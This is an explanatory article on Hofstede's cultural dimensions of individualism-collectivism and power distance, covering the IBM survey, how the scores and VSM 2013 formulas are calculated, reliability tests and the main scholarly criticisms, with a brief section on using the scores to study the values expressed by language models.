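# Individualism, collectivism and power distance: Hofstede's cultural dimensions, their critics and their use in judging AI systems

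## What individualism, collectivism and power distance mean

Individualism versus collectivism and power distance are two measures researchers use to compare the cultures of countries. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede (1928–2020) developed them from surveys of IBM employees in dozens of countries between 1967 and 1973. Individualism versus collectivism concerns how tightly a society ties people into groups. Power distance concerns how far the less powerful members of a society expect and accept unequal power. Hofstede gave each country a number on both, and these numbers became the usual shorthand for the difference between Western and East Asian societies in management courses and much of psychology. Researchers now also use them to study whose values an AI chatbot expresses, though the numbers mean less than their two-digit precision suggests.

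### Values, dimensions and country scores

Hofstede studied values, which he distinguished from attitudes. In *The Cultural Relativity of Organizational Practices and Theories* (1983), he gave "how do you like your boss?" as an example of a question about attitudes. Asking what type of boss someone would prefer, or what they would look for in an ideal job, reveals values, because the answers express what they want rather than how they see their workplace. In a later essay, *The concept of culture* (BBVA OpenMind), he described values as strong emotions with a minus and a plus pole, such as dirty versus clean or indecent versus decent. He thought that children pick up most of their values from their parents before the age of ten, and that many people therefore hold values they could not put into words. Researchers have to infer values from what people do, including how they answer questionnaires.

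Hofstede first tried to analyse the IBM survey answers person by person, but found that they made more sense when he compared the average answers of whole countries. Countries whose employees leaned one way on one question tended to lean the same way on certain others. A group of questions whose answers vary together like this defines a dimension, a scale on which countries can be placed. A country's score is calculated from many people's answers and shows its position relative to other countries.

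A pattern of this kind holds at the country level, between the averages of countries. Separate data are needed to tell whether it also holds at the person level, between individual people. Hofstede illustrated the difference with a statement that 60 percent of employees in country A and 40 percent in country B agree with. If one person is picked at random from each country, there is a 36 percent chance that only the person from A agrees, a 16 percent chance that only the person from B agrees, and a 48 percent chance that both give the same answer. He found that the Japanese on average wanted a strong authority more than the English did, but added that some English people wanted one more than quite a few Japanese.

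A country's score also has no meaning on its own. The Culture Factor, a company that sells training built on Hofstede's work, says in its *Frequently asked questions*, "Without comparison, a country score is meaningless." A country with 43 on individualism is individualist next to a country with 28 and collectivist next to one with 64. This is because Hofstede stretched the scale so that the lowest country came out near 0 and the highest near 100, so the two ends mark only the most extreme countries in his data. When later studies added Slovakia, its power distance came out at 104. The ratio between two scores is also meaningless. The United States has 91 on individualism and Guatemala 6, but Americans are not fifteen times as individualist as Guatemalans. And if every country moved the same distance towards individualism, their relative positions would not change. Hofstede believed that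 cultures do mostly change in parallel, as Komisarof and Akaliyski explain in *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism* (2025).

As a rule of thumb, The Culture Factor also counts a country scoring under 50 as collectivist and one scoring over 50 as individualist. This fits poorly with its own warning. In the ranking of 53 countries and regions that Hofstede (1994) used in *The Business of International Business is Culture*, India came 21st on individualism with a score of 48, so only 20 countries and regions scored above 50. The median score was 38.

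In *Dimensions do not exist*, a reply to his critic Brendan McSweeney, Hofstede (2002) called culture, values and dimensions "constructs", ideas that people invent to help them understand what they observe. He wrote that a construct is justified if it explains and predicts behaviour, and that researchers should drop it once it stops doing so. *Dimension data matrix*, a page on the website that carries his original data, likewise recommends taking the scores with a grain of salt. Hofstede had therefore already granted the objection that nobody has ever seen a dimension, but it remains open what the scores predict and about which people.

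### Individualism and collectivism

Hofstede defined the dimension of individualism and collectivism as "the degree to which individuals are integrated into groups". At the individualist end, ties between people are loose, and society expects adults to look after themselves and their immediate family. At the collectivist end, a person belongs from birth to a strong in-group, often an extended family but possibly a clan or village. The in-group protects its members for life, and they owe it loyalty in return.

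Suppose an engineer is offered a better job in a distant city. Near the individualist pole, the people around her expect her to weigh the work, the pay and her own plans and decide for herself, even if her parents disagree. Near the collectivist pole, the move is also her family's business. Someone has to look after her grandmother, and the uncle who found her her present job will feel slighted if she leaves. Outsiders tend to forget that the family has obligations to her too, and would take her in without question if her new employer went bankrupt.

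Hofstede drew the contrast through home, school and work. In his account, children in individualist cultures learn to think in terms of "I" and to form their own opinions, while children in collectivist cultures learn to think in terms of "we" and the group determines their opinions in advance. Employment is a calculated exchange in individualist cultures and something closer to a moral bond in collectivist ones. Hofstede advised that a manager who tells an employee directly what is wrong with his work may improve it in an individualist country, but in a collectivist one may destroy the employee's "face" and his loyalty. There, the manager would do better to send the message through someone both of them trust. Hofstede applied this advice to all East Asian and Third World countries, but the article offers no measurements of how employees there respond to feedback. He did caution that his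 lists of contrasts describe extremes and that most real cultures lie somewhere between.

In Hofstede's use of "collectivism", the collective is the in-group rather than the state, so the term does not refer to socialism or state ownership. *The 6D model of national culture*, a page on Hofstede's website, also distinguishes individualism from egoism and collectivism from closeness. It compares people in an individualist society to atoms flying about in a gas, and people in a collectivist society to atoms with fixed places in a crystal.

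That page also words the definition differently, as the extent to which people *feel* independent or interdependent. This changes the meaning, because ties between people are a feature of a society, but one person can feel independent when her neighbour doesn't. Hofstede later guarded against this confusion by specifying a "societal, not an individual characteristic" in a 2011 definition that Komisarof and Akaliyski quote.

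### Power distance

Power distance is the extent to which the less powerful members of organisations and institutions, including the family, "accept and expect that power is distributed unequally". A country where a few people hold most of the power therefore has a large power distance only if the people with less power regard this as normal.

Where power distance is small, an employee who thinks her manager's plan will fail tells him so in the meeting. They both see rank as a convenient division of roles, and she expects him to consult her before he decides. Where power distance is large, she keeps the thought to herself or lets an older colleague raise it in private. She expects instructions, and her ideal manager is what Hofstede called a benevolent autocrat, or "good father". He chose the family word deliberately, because he held that people bring to work the expectations and fears they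 first had of parents and teachers.

Hofstede argued in 1983 that leaders can be only as autocratic as the people they lead permit, because the values of the two groups usually complement each other. But expecting unequal power is different from accepting it, since a person can expect to be overruled and still resent it. An employee who stays silent because she fears for her job looks the same from outside as one who thinks silence is proper. A measure of power distance has to distinguish between these two employees to capture a value and not just working conditions.

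Collectivism and power distance are distinct, even though collectivist countries usually have large power distances. *Hofstede's Cultural Attitudes Research*, by the management professor H. Michael Boyd, lists Hofstede's scores by country. France has a high individualism score of 71 and a power distance of 68. Costa Rica scores 15 on individualism, near the bottom of the list, but its power distance of 35 is the same as Germany's.

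### The other four dimensions

Hofstede's full model has six dimensions, including four besides individualism versus collectivism and power distance. *Uncertainty avoidance* is the degree to which a society is uneasy with uncertainty and ambiguity and wants fixed rules and habits to guard against them. *Masculinity versus femininity* concerns the emotional roles of the sexes, with assertive, competitive men at one pole and modest, caring men and women at the other. The Culture Factor now labels it "Motivation towards Achievement and Success". *Long-term versus short-term orientation* contrasts thrift and perseverance for the future with respect for tradition and social obligation. It came from a questionnaire that Chinese scholars designed for students in 23 countries. *Indulgence versus restraint*, the latest addition, is the extent to which a society lets people follow their desires and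 enjoy life.

### Forerunners

Sociologists were asking Hofstede's questions long before he collected his data. In 1887 the German sociologist Ferdinand Tönnies contrasted *Gemeinschaft* (community), where kinship, neighbourhood and custom hold people together, with *Gesellschaft* (society), where people deal with one another through contracts and calculation. Komisarof and Akaliyski note that Hofstede associated collectivism with *Gemeinschaft* and individualism with *Gesellschaft*. Sociology also supplied a related contrast between particularism and universalism. In the older kind of community, how one should treat a person depends on the group that person belongs to (particularism), while modern societies claim to apply the same standards to everybody (universalism).

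Pairing individualism with collectivism brings in the assumption that collectivism is traditional and that societies become individualist as they modernize. Hofstede's figures gave this some support. Across his 50 countries, individualism had a correlation of 0.84 with national wealth per head around 1970, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation does not show whether wealth loosens the ties between people or loose ties help to create wealth.

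A closer model was a 1954 review of research on national character by the American sociologist Alex Inkeles and the psychologist Daniel Levinson. They looked for problems that every society has to solve, and their short list included the relation to authority and a person's conception of the self. Power distance corresponds to the first, and individualism, together with masculinity, to the second. Hofstede recalled in the BBVA OpenMind essay that he recognised these dilemmas in his IBM results once he compared countries. The agreement between theory and data was partly his own doing, because by his account in 1983 the statistics had put individualism and power distance in a single factor, and he split it in two by theoretical reasoning about such basic problems.

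### Original scores for seven countries

The scores below are Hofstede's original country scores, which combine the IBM data with later additions. They come from Boyd's list, which marks the estimated values.

| Country | Individualism | Power distance | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 91 | 40 | IBM data |
| Netherlands | 80 | 38 | IBM data |
| India | 48 | 77 | IBM data |
| Japan | 46 | 54 | IBM data |
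| China | 20 | 80 | Estimate |
| South Korea | 18 | 60 | IBM data |
| Guatemala | 6 | 95 | IBM data |

China's scores deserve some suspicion. The country is not among the 50 that Hofstede listed in 1983, and for places without survey data he relied on what Komisarof and Akaliyski describe as informed estimates by cultural experts. Using the original scores to contrast Americans with Chinese therefore means comparing a survey result with an estimate.

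Japan's ranking is also surprising. It tied for 22nd most individualist of the 53 countries and regions, a little above the middle, though writers on culture routinely use it as the collectivist contrast to the United States. It scored 28 points higher than South Korea, and higher than Greece (35) or Portugal (27). In 1983 Hofstede himself placed Japan "in the middle" with India, Austria and Spain. Japan did score 45 points below the United States, but almost every country outside the English-speaking world and north-western Europe also scored well below it.

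Japan's reputation for collectivism seems to come more from written descriptions of the country than from its scores. Komisarof and Akaliyski counted 40 mentions of Japan in the individualism chapter of Hofstede's main book, nearly all of which link it with collectivism. An influential 1991 psychological theory then reinforced the reputation by contrasting an interdependent Japanese self with an independent American one. Japan and the United States no longer differ in the revised individualism scores that The Culture Factor has published since October 2023.

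### Language models and the question of whose values they express

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, calculates which words are likely to follow a stretch of text. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing, including web pages, books and computer code, by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its predictions improve. The model picks up grammar, facts and patterns in how people praise, blame and advise one another. English makes up a large share of that writing, and people who publish little online contribute little to it. The developers then tune the model by training it further on examples of good answers, on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and often on written principles, which makes some kinds of reply more likely than others. If the engineer with the job offer asks a chatbot what to do, the reply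 may start from her ambitions or from her grandmother, and it may treat her parents' objection as advice or as something close to a veto. Usually no one at the company chose between these, and the tendency results from the training text and the tuning together. The same model also answers people in Guatemala City, Seoul and Amsterdam, so researchers ask whose values its answers reflect. Hofstede's scores were an obvious basis for comparison because they already gave a number for each country.

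## The IBM survey and how country scores are calculated

### Two rounds of an employee survey

IBM hired Hofstede in 1965 to work on personnel research, and he helped to build an ordinary employee opinion survey there. According to an online exhibition about Geert Hofstede, his team held in-depth interviews and then wrote about 150 questions on everyday matters such as salary, job security and relations with bosses, to be answered on a scale from 1 to 5. Staff in more than 70 countries returned about 116,000 questionnaires in two rounds, in 1967–1969 and 1971–1973. The team did not write the questions to reveal national differences in values, as Hofstede and his later collaborator Michael Minkov acknowledged in a manual for researchers. Hofstede picked out the useful ones afterwards. When IBM declined to let him study the data on company time, he left in 1973 and took the database with him.

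The data were valuable because the respondents were so alike. Systems engineers in Bogotá and Oslo worked for the same company and did much the same job, so any consistent difference between their answers might well come from nationality. Hofstede compared people within seven occupational categories, because otherwise a country whose sample included many secretaries would have differed from one with many engineers for reasons unrelated to culture. Samples that are alike in every measurable respect except nationality are called matched samples. Matching makes comparisons between countries fairer, but it doesn't show whether IBM staff resemble their compatriots.

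Hofstede's 1980 book, *Culture's Consequences*, covered 40 countries. Komisarof and Akaliyski report that a country qualified if at least eight people had answered in each of at least four of the seven categories, so 32 respondents could be enough. Hofstede later relaxed the rule and added ten countries with samples of 56 to 132 people. The Arab countries had too few respondents even under the relaxed rule, so he combined them into one Arabic-speaking region. He reported 79 respondents there in the first round and 62 in the second, spread over seven countries from Libya to Kuwait. The region ranked seventh out of 53 on power distance.

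### Why Hofstede compared country averages

Hofstede sorted the answers by age, sex, job level, years at IBM and country. Sorting by country gave the clearest patterns. Secretaries answered differently from engineers, but ranking the countries by their secretaries' answers gave the same order as ranking them by their engineers' answers. If the differences between countries had only reflected who happened to be in each sample, there would be no reason to expect the two rankings to match.

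Hofstede then treated each of the 40 countries as a single case, represented by its average answer to each question. Factor analysis, which he used for much of this work, finds groups of questions whose averages vary together and gives each country a score on each group. Averaging over hundreds of people cancels out much of the noise in individual answers. But it also reduces a database of over 100,000 questionnaires to 40 data points, and patterns among so few points are much more likely to arise by chance.

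While on leave in 1971–1973, Hofstede taught at a business school in Lausanne and gave the questionnaire to its international students. He found the same dimensions, an early sign that the patterns were not peculiar to IBM.

### The 1980 power distance index

Hofstede built the power distance index from three questions. The central one, as EBSCO describes it, asked how often employees are afraid to express disagreement with their managers. The other two used short descriptions of four kinds of boss:

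- an autocratic boss, who decides and expects obedience;
- a persuasive or paternalistic boss, who decides alone but explains the decision;
- a consultative boss, who asks for opinions before deciding;
- a democratic boss, who leaves the decision to the group.

Employees said which description came closest to their own boss, and which boss they would prefer to work under. The formula in *Culture's Consequences* was:

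$$\text{PDI} = 135 - 25a + p - c$$

Here *a* is the average answer to the fear question, from 1 (very frequently) to 5 (very seldom), *p* is the percentage of employees who saw their own boss as autocratic or paternalistic, and *c* is the percentage who preferred a consultative boss. If the average answer is 3, 50 percent of employees describe their boss as autocratic or paternalistic, and 60 percent prefer a consultative one, the index is 135 − 75 + 50 − 60 = 50.

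Multiplying the average by 25 lets each of the three questions change the index by the same maximum amount. The average can vary by at most four points, which becomes 100 after multiplication, the same range as a percentage. Adding 135 only shifts the results into a convenient range. The index could theoretically run from −90 to 210, but actual country scores fell roughly between 0 and 100.

Two of the three questions are about what the workplace is like and one is about what employees want, so the index does not separate employees who accept unequal power from those who expect it. Hofstede combined the questions because their answers were correlated across countries. In countries where more employees reported fear, fewer wanted a consultative boss. This is some evidence that people's wishes adapt to the bosses they have, though only at the country level.

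### Individualism as a pattern in work goals

The individualism score came from a different part of the questionnaire, which asked how important various things would be in an ideal job. Hofstede ran a factor analysis on the country averages for 14 such work goals. One of the two factors he found had these goals at its ends:

| Individualist pole | Collectivist pole |
|---|---|
| Personal time: a job that leaves enough time for personal or family life | Training: opportunities to improve skills or learn new ones |
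| Freedom: considerable freedom to approach the job in one's own way | Physical conditions: good ventilation, lighting and work space |
| Challenge: work that gives a sense of personal accomplishment | Use of skills: full use of one's abilities on the job |

Hofstede multiplied each country's factor score by 25 and added 50, which again put most countries between 0 and 100. The American score of 91 corresponds to a factor score of 1.64.

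Good ventilation has no obvious connection to loyalty to a clan. Hofstede reasoned that the three goals on the left make an employee more independent of the company, while those on the right are things the company provides for the employee. The analysis used relative importance, so a country moved towards the collectivist pole if its employees rated training and working conditions highly *compared with* their other goals. Hofstede himself pointed out that people in rich countries may take decent working conditions for granted and therefore rate them lower. This explanation is sensible, but it suggests that the index partly measures how comfortable conditions were in IBM's offices and the surrounding country.

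### The VSM 2013 formulas

Colleagues began asking for the questionnaire before the book came out. Hofstede sent it with some hesitation, and issued improved versions in 1982, 1994, 2008 and 2013. He called it the Values Survey Module because researchers could insert it into their own surveys. The latest version, VSM 2013, has 24 questions about values, four for each of the six dimensions. Geert Hofstede's *VSM 2013* page offers it free for research, along with user-contributed translations posted "without quality control".

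Few of the 1980 questions are left in the two scales. Both descriptions of bosses have gone, and of the six work goals above only personal time remains. The formulas are:

$$\text{PDI} = 35(m_{07} - m_{02}) + 25(m_{20} - m_{23}) + C_{pd}$$

$$\text{IDV} = 35(m_{04} - m_{01}) + 35(m_{09} - m_{06}) + C_{ic}$$

Each *m* is the average answer to the question with that number, and each *C* is a constant that the researcher chooses. Geert Hofstede BV's *Values Survey Module 2013 Questionnaire* (2013) opens with questions about the ideal job, whose answers are numbered from 1, "of utmost importance", to 5, "of very little or no importance". A high average therefore means people care *less* about the item, which is why the subtractions look reversed. The example below uses invented averages for two samples of nurses, one in country A and one in country B.

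| Question | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| 01. Time for personal or home life | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 04. Security of employment | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 06. Interesting work | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 09. A job that family and friends respect | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 02. A boss one can respect | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 07. A boss who consults one | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 20. Subordinates afraid to contradict their boss (1 = never, 5 = always) | 2.6 | 3.4 |
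| 23. Avoid having two bosses at all cost (1 = strongly agree, 5 = strongly disagree) | 2.8 | 2.2 |

For individualism, country A gets 35(2.4 − 1.8) + 35(2.9 − 1.7) = 21 + 42 = 63, and country B gets 35(1.6 − 2.1) + 35(2.3 − 2.0) = −17.5 + 10.5 = −7. The nurses in A care more than those in B about free time and interesting work, and less about having a secure job that their families respect. For power distance, A gets 3.5 − 5 = −1.5 and B gets 21 + 30 = 51.

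These are the results before the constant is added. *CulFiT* (2025), a paper on training language models in cultural knowledge, mentions two uses for the constant. A researcher can use it to bring all the scores between 0 and 100. Adding 25, for example, gives A and B individualism scores of 88 and 18. A researcher can also use it to align new data with old. If A were the United States, adding 28 would give it Hofstede's score of 91 and put B at 21. The gap is 70 points either way, and *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) notes that the constant cancels out when a researcher only compares one profile with another. But any single VSM 2013 score depends on the constant the researcher chose.

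### Rules for using the questionnaire

The manual allows comparisons only between matched samples. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) explains that respondents should have the same gender, age group, education and occupation, so a researcher cannot compare an Italian chef with a Japanese engineer.

In 2013 Hofstede responded to a study in which Oliver Fischer and Ahmad Al-Issa had given the 1994 version of the questionnaire to 329 students from seven Arab societies at a university in the United Arab Emirates. They were surprised that the results did not match his old scores for the Arab region. Hofstede replied that they had compared students in 2006 with IBM employees around 1970, and that only similar scores would have been surprising. He did not expect new studies to reproduce his country scores, but thought they usually reproduce the differences between countries. The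 seven groups of students could validly be compared with one another, and he thought the researchers had overlooked this comparison, the most interesting part of their data.

*DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) gives the manual's minimums as ten countries and 20 respondents per country, with 50 respondents recommended. Twenty is very few because the multipliers in the formulas also enlarge chance errors. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1, which is plausible on a five-point scale, and the answers to the four questions are unrelated, the standard error of an individualism score (roughly the size of a typical chance error) is about 16 points with 20 respondents and 10 points with 50. Researchers also need many countries to find out whether the questions belong together, since any two questions will correlate perfectly across only two countries if the averages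 differ at all.

### Correlations with wealth, latitude and other national statistics

Hofstede's main argument for the original scores was that they matched country data unrelated to IBM. The second edition of *Culture's Consequences* (2001) lists more than 400 significant correlations for the first five dimensions. According to his BBVA OpenMind essay, for example, countries with larger power distances tended to have more unequal incomes, more respect for elders, and more polarised and violent politics. People in more individualist countries walked faster, had weaker family ties and used the word "I" more often. Individualism also correlated closely with national wealth.

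Hofstede reported that a country's latitude alone accounted for 43 percent of the variation in the power distance index across 50 countries. Adding population size brought this to 51 percent, and adding wealth to 58 percent. Countries closer to the equator had larger power distances, as did more populous and poorer ones. Hofstede suggested that people in cold climates had to master nature to survive and so learned to act on their own initiative, while in warm climates the main threat came from other people, which favoured obedience to a central authority. The correlation with latitude fits both this explanation and a simpler one based on colonial rule, since most of the countries that Europeans colonised and governed from above lie in or near the tropics.

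The original scores are very unlikely to be just noise, because a meaningless ranking of countries would not correlate with income inequality and walking speed. Still, the 400 correlations are not 400 separate pieces of evidence. With 40 or 50 countries, a correlation of about 0.3 counts as significant, and one in twenty comparisons between unrelated numbers will pass the usual significance test by chance. Rich countries also differ from poor ones in many ways, including family size, so any measure that correlates with wealth will also correlate with many other things. Hofstede knew this and tested whether wealth could explain the correlations instead, but such closely related influences are hard to separate with so few countries.

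### Internal consistency and the 2021 test of VSM 2013

If four questions measure the same dimension, countries that score high on one should tend to score high on the others. Researchers usually check this with Cronbach's alpha, which for standardised questions depends only on the number of questions *k* and the average correlation between them, $\bar{r}$:

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar{r}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{r}}$$

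By convention, an alpha above 0.70 is acceptable. In 1980, Hofstede's three power distance questions had an alpha of 0.84 across countries, and his six work goals had an alpha of 0.77. The formula gives average correlations of about 0.64 and 0.36. Both alphas are good, but Hofstede had chosen the questions after seeing which country averages were correlated, so they were bound to look consistent in the same data.

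Later versions did worse. When Paul Spector and colleagues tried the 1994 version in 23 countries, they found mostly poor alphas, some of them negative. Hofstede answered that the country scores were well established as valid, so the scales had to be reliable, and that badly matched samples might be to blame. Spector and a colleague then adjusted for the make-up of the samples and found no improvement. Hofstede's reply also has a gap, because the hundreds of correlations with national statistics support the scores he calculated from the IBM questions but provide little evidence about a new questionnaire made mostly of other questions.

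Gerlach and Eriksson (2021), in *Measuring Cultural Dimensions*, ran the first large test of VSM 2013. They included its questions on individualism, power distance and indulgence in an international survey about how people react when others break social norms. The survey had 22,863 participants in 57 countries, an average of about 400 per country. Four in five were students, and the average age was 25. To address the objection about matching, they also calculated the alphas for a more uniform group of 8,620 female students aged 18 to 28. They then compared the new country scores with Hofstede's originals and with scores that Vas Taras and colleagues had pooled from studies conducted in 2000–2010.

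| Scale | Alpha, everyone | Alpha, female students | Correlation with original scores | Correlation with pooled scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Power distance | −0.71 | −0.34 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Indulgence | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.28 | Not available |

An alpha of 0.04 means that countries' answers to the four individualism questions were almost uncorrelated. The negative alpha for power distance is worse, because it implies an average correlation of about −0.12. A country that leaned towards large power distance on one question was slightly more likely to lean the other way on another. Gerlach and Eriksson had set 0.60 as the minimum for an adequate correlation with earlier scores and 0.40 as the minimum for an inconclusive one. Only the 0.41 correlation reached 0.40.

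Hofstede's reply to Fischer and Al-Issa does not explain the low correlations. Adding a constant to every country's score leaves a correlation unchanged, because it depends only on the countries' relative positions, which he said new studies usually reproduce. The samples did reflect some national differences. In the 46 countries where Gerlach and Eriksson could make the comparison, their participants' views on personal autonomy correlated at 0.65 with those of the national samples in the World Values Survey. It matters, though, that many of the students can have had little experience of bosses. Fifty years of cultural change might also have lowered the correlations with the original scores, but it would not explain why answers to the four questions on a scale are inconsistent with one another today.

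Of the four power distance items, the statement about avoiding two bosses matched the original scores best, with a correlation of 0.54. Gerlach and Eriksson take this as a sign that the newer wording is at fault, because they consider this statement the only one of the four that resembles a question from the IBM survey. But the question about subordinates who are afraid to contradict their boss plainly descends from the central question in the 1980 index, and it correlated at just 0.14. On the individualism scale, personal time, the only goal kept from 1980, correlated at −0.20. Returning to the old questions might therefore not be enough to fix the questionnaire. Gerlach and Eriksson advise researchers to measure individualism and power distance with other instruments.

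## Objections to treating a company survey as a measure of national culture

The poor results for VSM 2013 do not touch the original scores, which Hofstede calculated from other questions. Critics of the original scores have a more basic complaint: a survey of one company's employees could not measure national culture, however carefully he analysed it. The management scholar Brendan McSweeney made the best-known version of this case in *Hofstede's Model of National Cultural Differences and their Consequences* (2002), subtitled "A triumph of faith – a failure of analysis". He broke the step from IBM questionnaires to national cultures into a chain of assumptions and argued that Hofstede had justified none of them. The main ones are:

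- A few IBM employees can stand for the population of their country.
- IBM has the same company culture everywhere, and each occupation has the same culture everywhere, so both cancel out when one compares, say, engineers in two countries.
- Answers to questions about work reveal values that people also hold at home, at school and in politics.
- National culture explains the differences that remain, rather than laws, wages or anything else that varies between countries.

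Hofstede called McSweeney's article a diatribe. He complained mainly that McSweeney criticized the IBM data but did not discuss the evidence from outside IBM. McSweeney answered in the same issue of the journal with *The Essentials of Scholarship* (2002), and the editors then closed the exchange.

### Whether IBM staff can stand for their country

McSweeney counted only six countries with more than 1,000 respondents in both rounds of the survey, and 15 with fewer than 200. In Pakistan, 37 employees answered in the first round and 70 in the second. Singapore, Taiwan and Hong Kong took part only once, with 58, 71 and 88 respondents. If the standard deviation of answers to the fear question was about 1, and answers to the three questions behind the index were unrelated, chance alone would typically shift Singapore's power distance index by up to 10 points, compared with 2 or 3 points for a country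 with 1,000 respondents.

Surveying more IBM staff would fix the problem of small samples, but McSweeney also denied that IBM staff are typical of the rest of their country's population. He argued that if their average matched the nation's, the average of every tennis club and political party in the country should match it too.

Hofstede's design does not depend on IBM staff being typical. He replied that he had measured *differences* between countries, and that any "functionally equivalent" samples can show these. Let *x* be the average answer of IBM staff in a country, *n* the average for its whole population, and *d* the amount by which IBM staff depart from that average. For countries A and B:

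$$x_A - x_B = (n_A - n_B) + (d_A - d_B)$$

The comparison works if the two *d*s are equal, even if both are large. A survey of tennis clubs would work equally well if tennis attracted the same sort of people in every country.

The design is also weak here, because the same job can attract different sorts of people in different countries. Komisarof and Akaliyski point out that IBM's staff were mostly educated and middle class, which describes an ordinary person in France but only about the top 5 percent in India. They add that younger, better-educated people in big cities tend to hold more individualist values. Suppose that IBM staff were 5 points more individualist than the average French person and 25 points more individualist than the average Indian. The real gap between the two countries would then be 43 points, rather than the 23 in the original scores. This kind of bias may explain why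 India (48) scored above Greece (35), which Komisarof and Akaliyski find puzzling. But it makes poor countries look more individualist than they are, so it can't have created the overall pattern in which rich countries score higher.

The assumption that company culture cancels out is harder to test. It fails if IBM affected its staff differently in different countries. For example, a rule allowing employees to complain to someone above their manager might embolden people in one country and go unused in another. Hofstede pointed to a separate 1980s project in which he and his colleagues compared 20 organisational units in Denmark and the Netherlands. The units differed strongly in their practices but only weakly in their values. If that holds elsewhere, IBM probably had little effect on the work goals behind the individualism score. The finding gives less support to the power distance index,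 because two of its three questions are about conditions in the workplace, which a company can change.

Hofstede's better evidence came from his course in Lausanne, where the main differences between countries reappeared among 362 managers from about 30 countries. These managers worked for other organisations and all answered in English, whereas IBM had used translations, so neither IBM nor the translators can have produced the differences. Later researchers put the IBM questions to airline pilots, consumers, members of national elites and other groups. Hofstede admitted that these replications usually confirmed most but not all of the dimensions, and not always the same ones. His later collaborator Minkov (2017) went further in *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture*, writing that nobody had ever fully replicated the model and that it "rests partly on faith", a word McSweeney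 had used and Hofstede had rejected.

Researchers can meet all these objections about who answered by surveying representative samples of whole populations, as several have since done.

### Why wanting training should count as collectivist

Even a perfect sample would not fix questions that measure the wrong thing. A question has face validity if it appears to an ordinary reader to measure what the researcher says it measures. Komisarof and Akaliyski list the poor face validity of the original individualism items among the problems that scholars largely agree on. None of Hofstede's three collectivist work goals mentions an in-group, protection or loyalty.

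Time for personal or family life is the only one of the six goals that mentions relatives, and it counts as individualist. An employee who wants time to look after her grandmother therefore helps raise her country's individualism score. Brewer and Venaik (2011), in *Individualism–Collectivism in Hofstede and GLOBE*, noticed that this conflicts with GLOBE, a later study of culture and leadership in 62 societies, which treated ageing parents living with their children as a sign of collectivism. The other goals are not much clearer. Challenge counts as individualist and use of skills as collectivist, though many people would struggle to distinguish them. An employee might want training because she is loyal to the firm or because she plans to leave it.

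Brewer and Venaik suggest renaming the individualism index "Self-orientation vs Work-orientation". This name fits the survey questions better, since one end of the index is about keeping some time and freedom for oneself and the other is about the job and what it offers.

Hofstede's defenders answer that a measure should be judged by what it predicts, not by how its questions look. This has some merit, because if countries where people ask for good ventilation also turn out to have strong family ties, the question is informative even if nobody can say why. Hofstede did report such a correlation with family ties. But prediction alone doesn't show what a number measures. Children with bigger feet read better because they tend to be older and have had more schooling, yet shoe size doesn't measure literacy. National wealth could likewise explain both the individualism scores and the differences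 they predict. Its correlation of 0.84 with the scores means that the two share about 70 percent of their variation. The defence therefore gives researchers a reason to keep using the scores to predict differences between countries, but a much weaker reason to say they measure collectivism. Researchers could meet this objection with better questions but not with more respondents.

### From work to the rest of life, and from differences to causes

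IBM's employees answered at work, mostly about work, and McSweeney thought their answers could reveal little about families or governments. Hofstede replied that McSweeney's criticism of how he read survey answers, if correct, would invalidate every cross-cultural study that uses surveys or tests. That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the criticism is wrong. The correlations with evidence from outside the workplace are a better reply, because they show that countries whose employees answer differently also differ in other ways. They do not show that a person holds the same values in every setting, since someone may insist on autonomy at work and still let her parents decide whom she marries.

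Even if the same values did appear everywhere, they might not come from culture. Employees may be afraid to contradict their managers because they were brought up to respect rank, or because jobs are scarce and the law lets a manager sack them on the spot. The IBM questions cannot separate these explanations, however many people answer them. Hofstede conceded much of this, writing that economic, political or institutional factors often explain behaviour better than culture does, and that his correlations implied nothing about cause and effect.

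Hofstede was less careful elsewhere. *Claiming Too Much, Delivering Too Little* (McSweeney, Brown and Iliopoulou, 2016) quotes his claim in the second edition of *Culture's Consequences* that his dimensions "affect human thinking, feeling, and acting" in predictable ways. The paper tests an example he repeated in several books. Masculine countries such as Ireland, Britain and the United States supposedly settle industrial disputes by a good fight, while feminine ones such as Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden prefer to negotiate. The table lists the six countries from most to least masculine, with annual working days lost to labour disputes per 1,000 employees.

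| Country | 1996–2000 | 2001–2005 |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 91 | 30 |
| Great Britain | 21 | 26 |
| United States | 61 | 13 |
| Denmark | 296 | 36 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 12 |
| Sweden | 9 | 34 |

If Hofstede were right, the numbers would fall from top to bottom. Only one of the 12 rankings was correct, that of the United States in the earlier period, whereas a random order would get two right on average. McSweeney and colleagues also tried an easier test, which required only that the three masculine countries lose more days than the three feminine ones, but the prediction failed in nine of the ten years.

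The test covers only six countries, and a national strike in 1998 accounts for most of Denmark's 296 days. Without Denmark, the three masculine countries did lose more days than the other two in the earlier period, though not in the later one. The test also concerns masculinity rather than individualism, although McSweeney and colleagues report that a second prediction, based on power distance, also failed. The result is stronger evidence against Hofstede's habit of using scores to explain national behaviour than against the scores themselves. Still, he had said that researchers should drop a dimension when it stops predicting, and he kept this example in print for about twenty years.

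### Whether nations have cultures

The accounting researcher Rachel Baskerville rejected Hofstede's scores as a measure of culture in *Hofstede Never Studied Culture* (2003). Other accounting researchers had been using the scores to explain why accounting practices differ between countries, and she thought they had mistaken national statistics for culture. She argued that nations and cultures do not coincide, citing an encyclopaedia that described 98 cultures in 48 African countries and 81 in 32 Western European countries. She added that anthropologists, who specialise in studying culture, had largely given up comparing cultures by indices. They try to understand a way of life from the inside, which a researcher cannot do by comparing scores.

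Hofstede responded in the same journal with a short note, *What is culture?* (2003). He had already conceded in 2001 that nations are not the best units for studying culture, but said that they are usually the only ones available and "better than nothing". Yugoslavia shows the problem with using them. Hofstede first gave the country a single score, and after it broke up he divided the old sample into Croats, Serbs and Slovenes, so the same employees' answers were used to describe first one national culture and then three.

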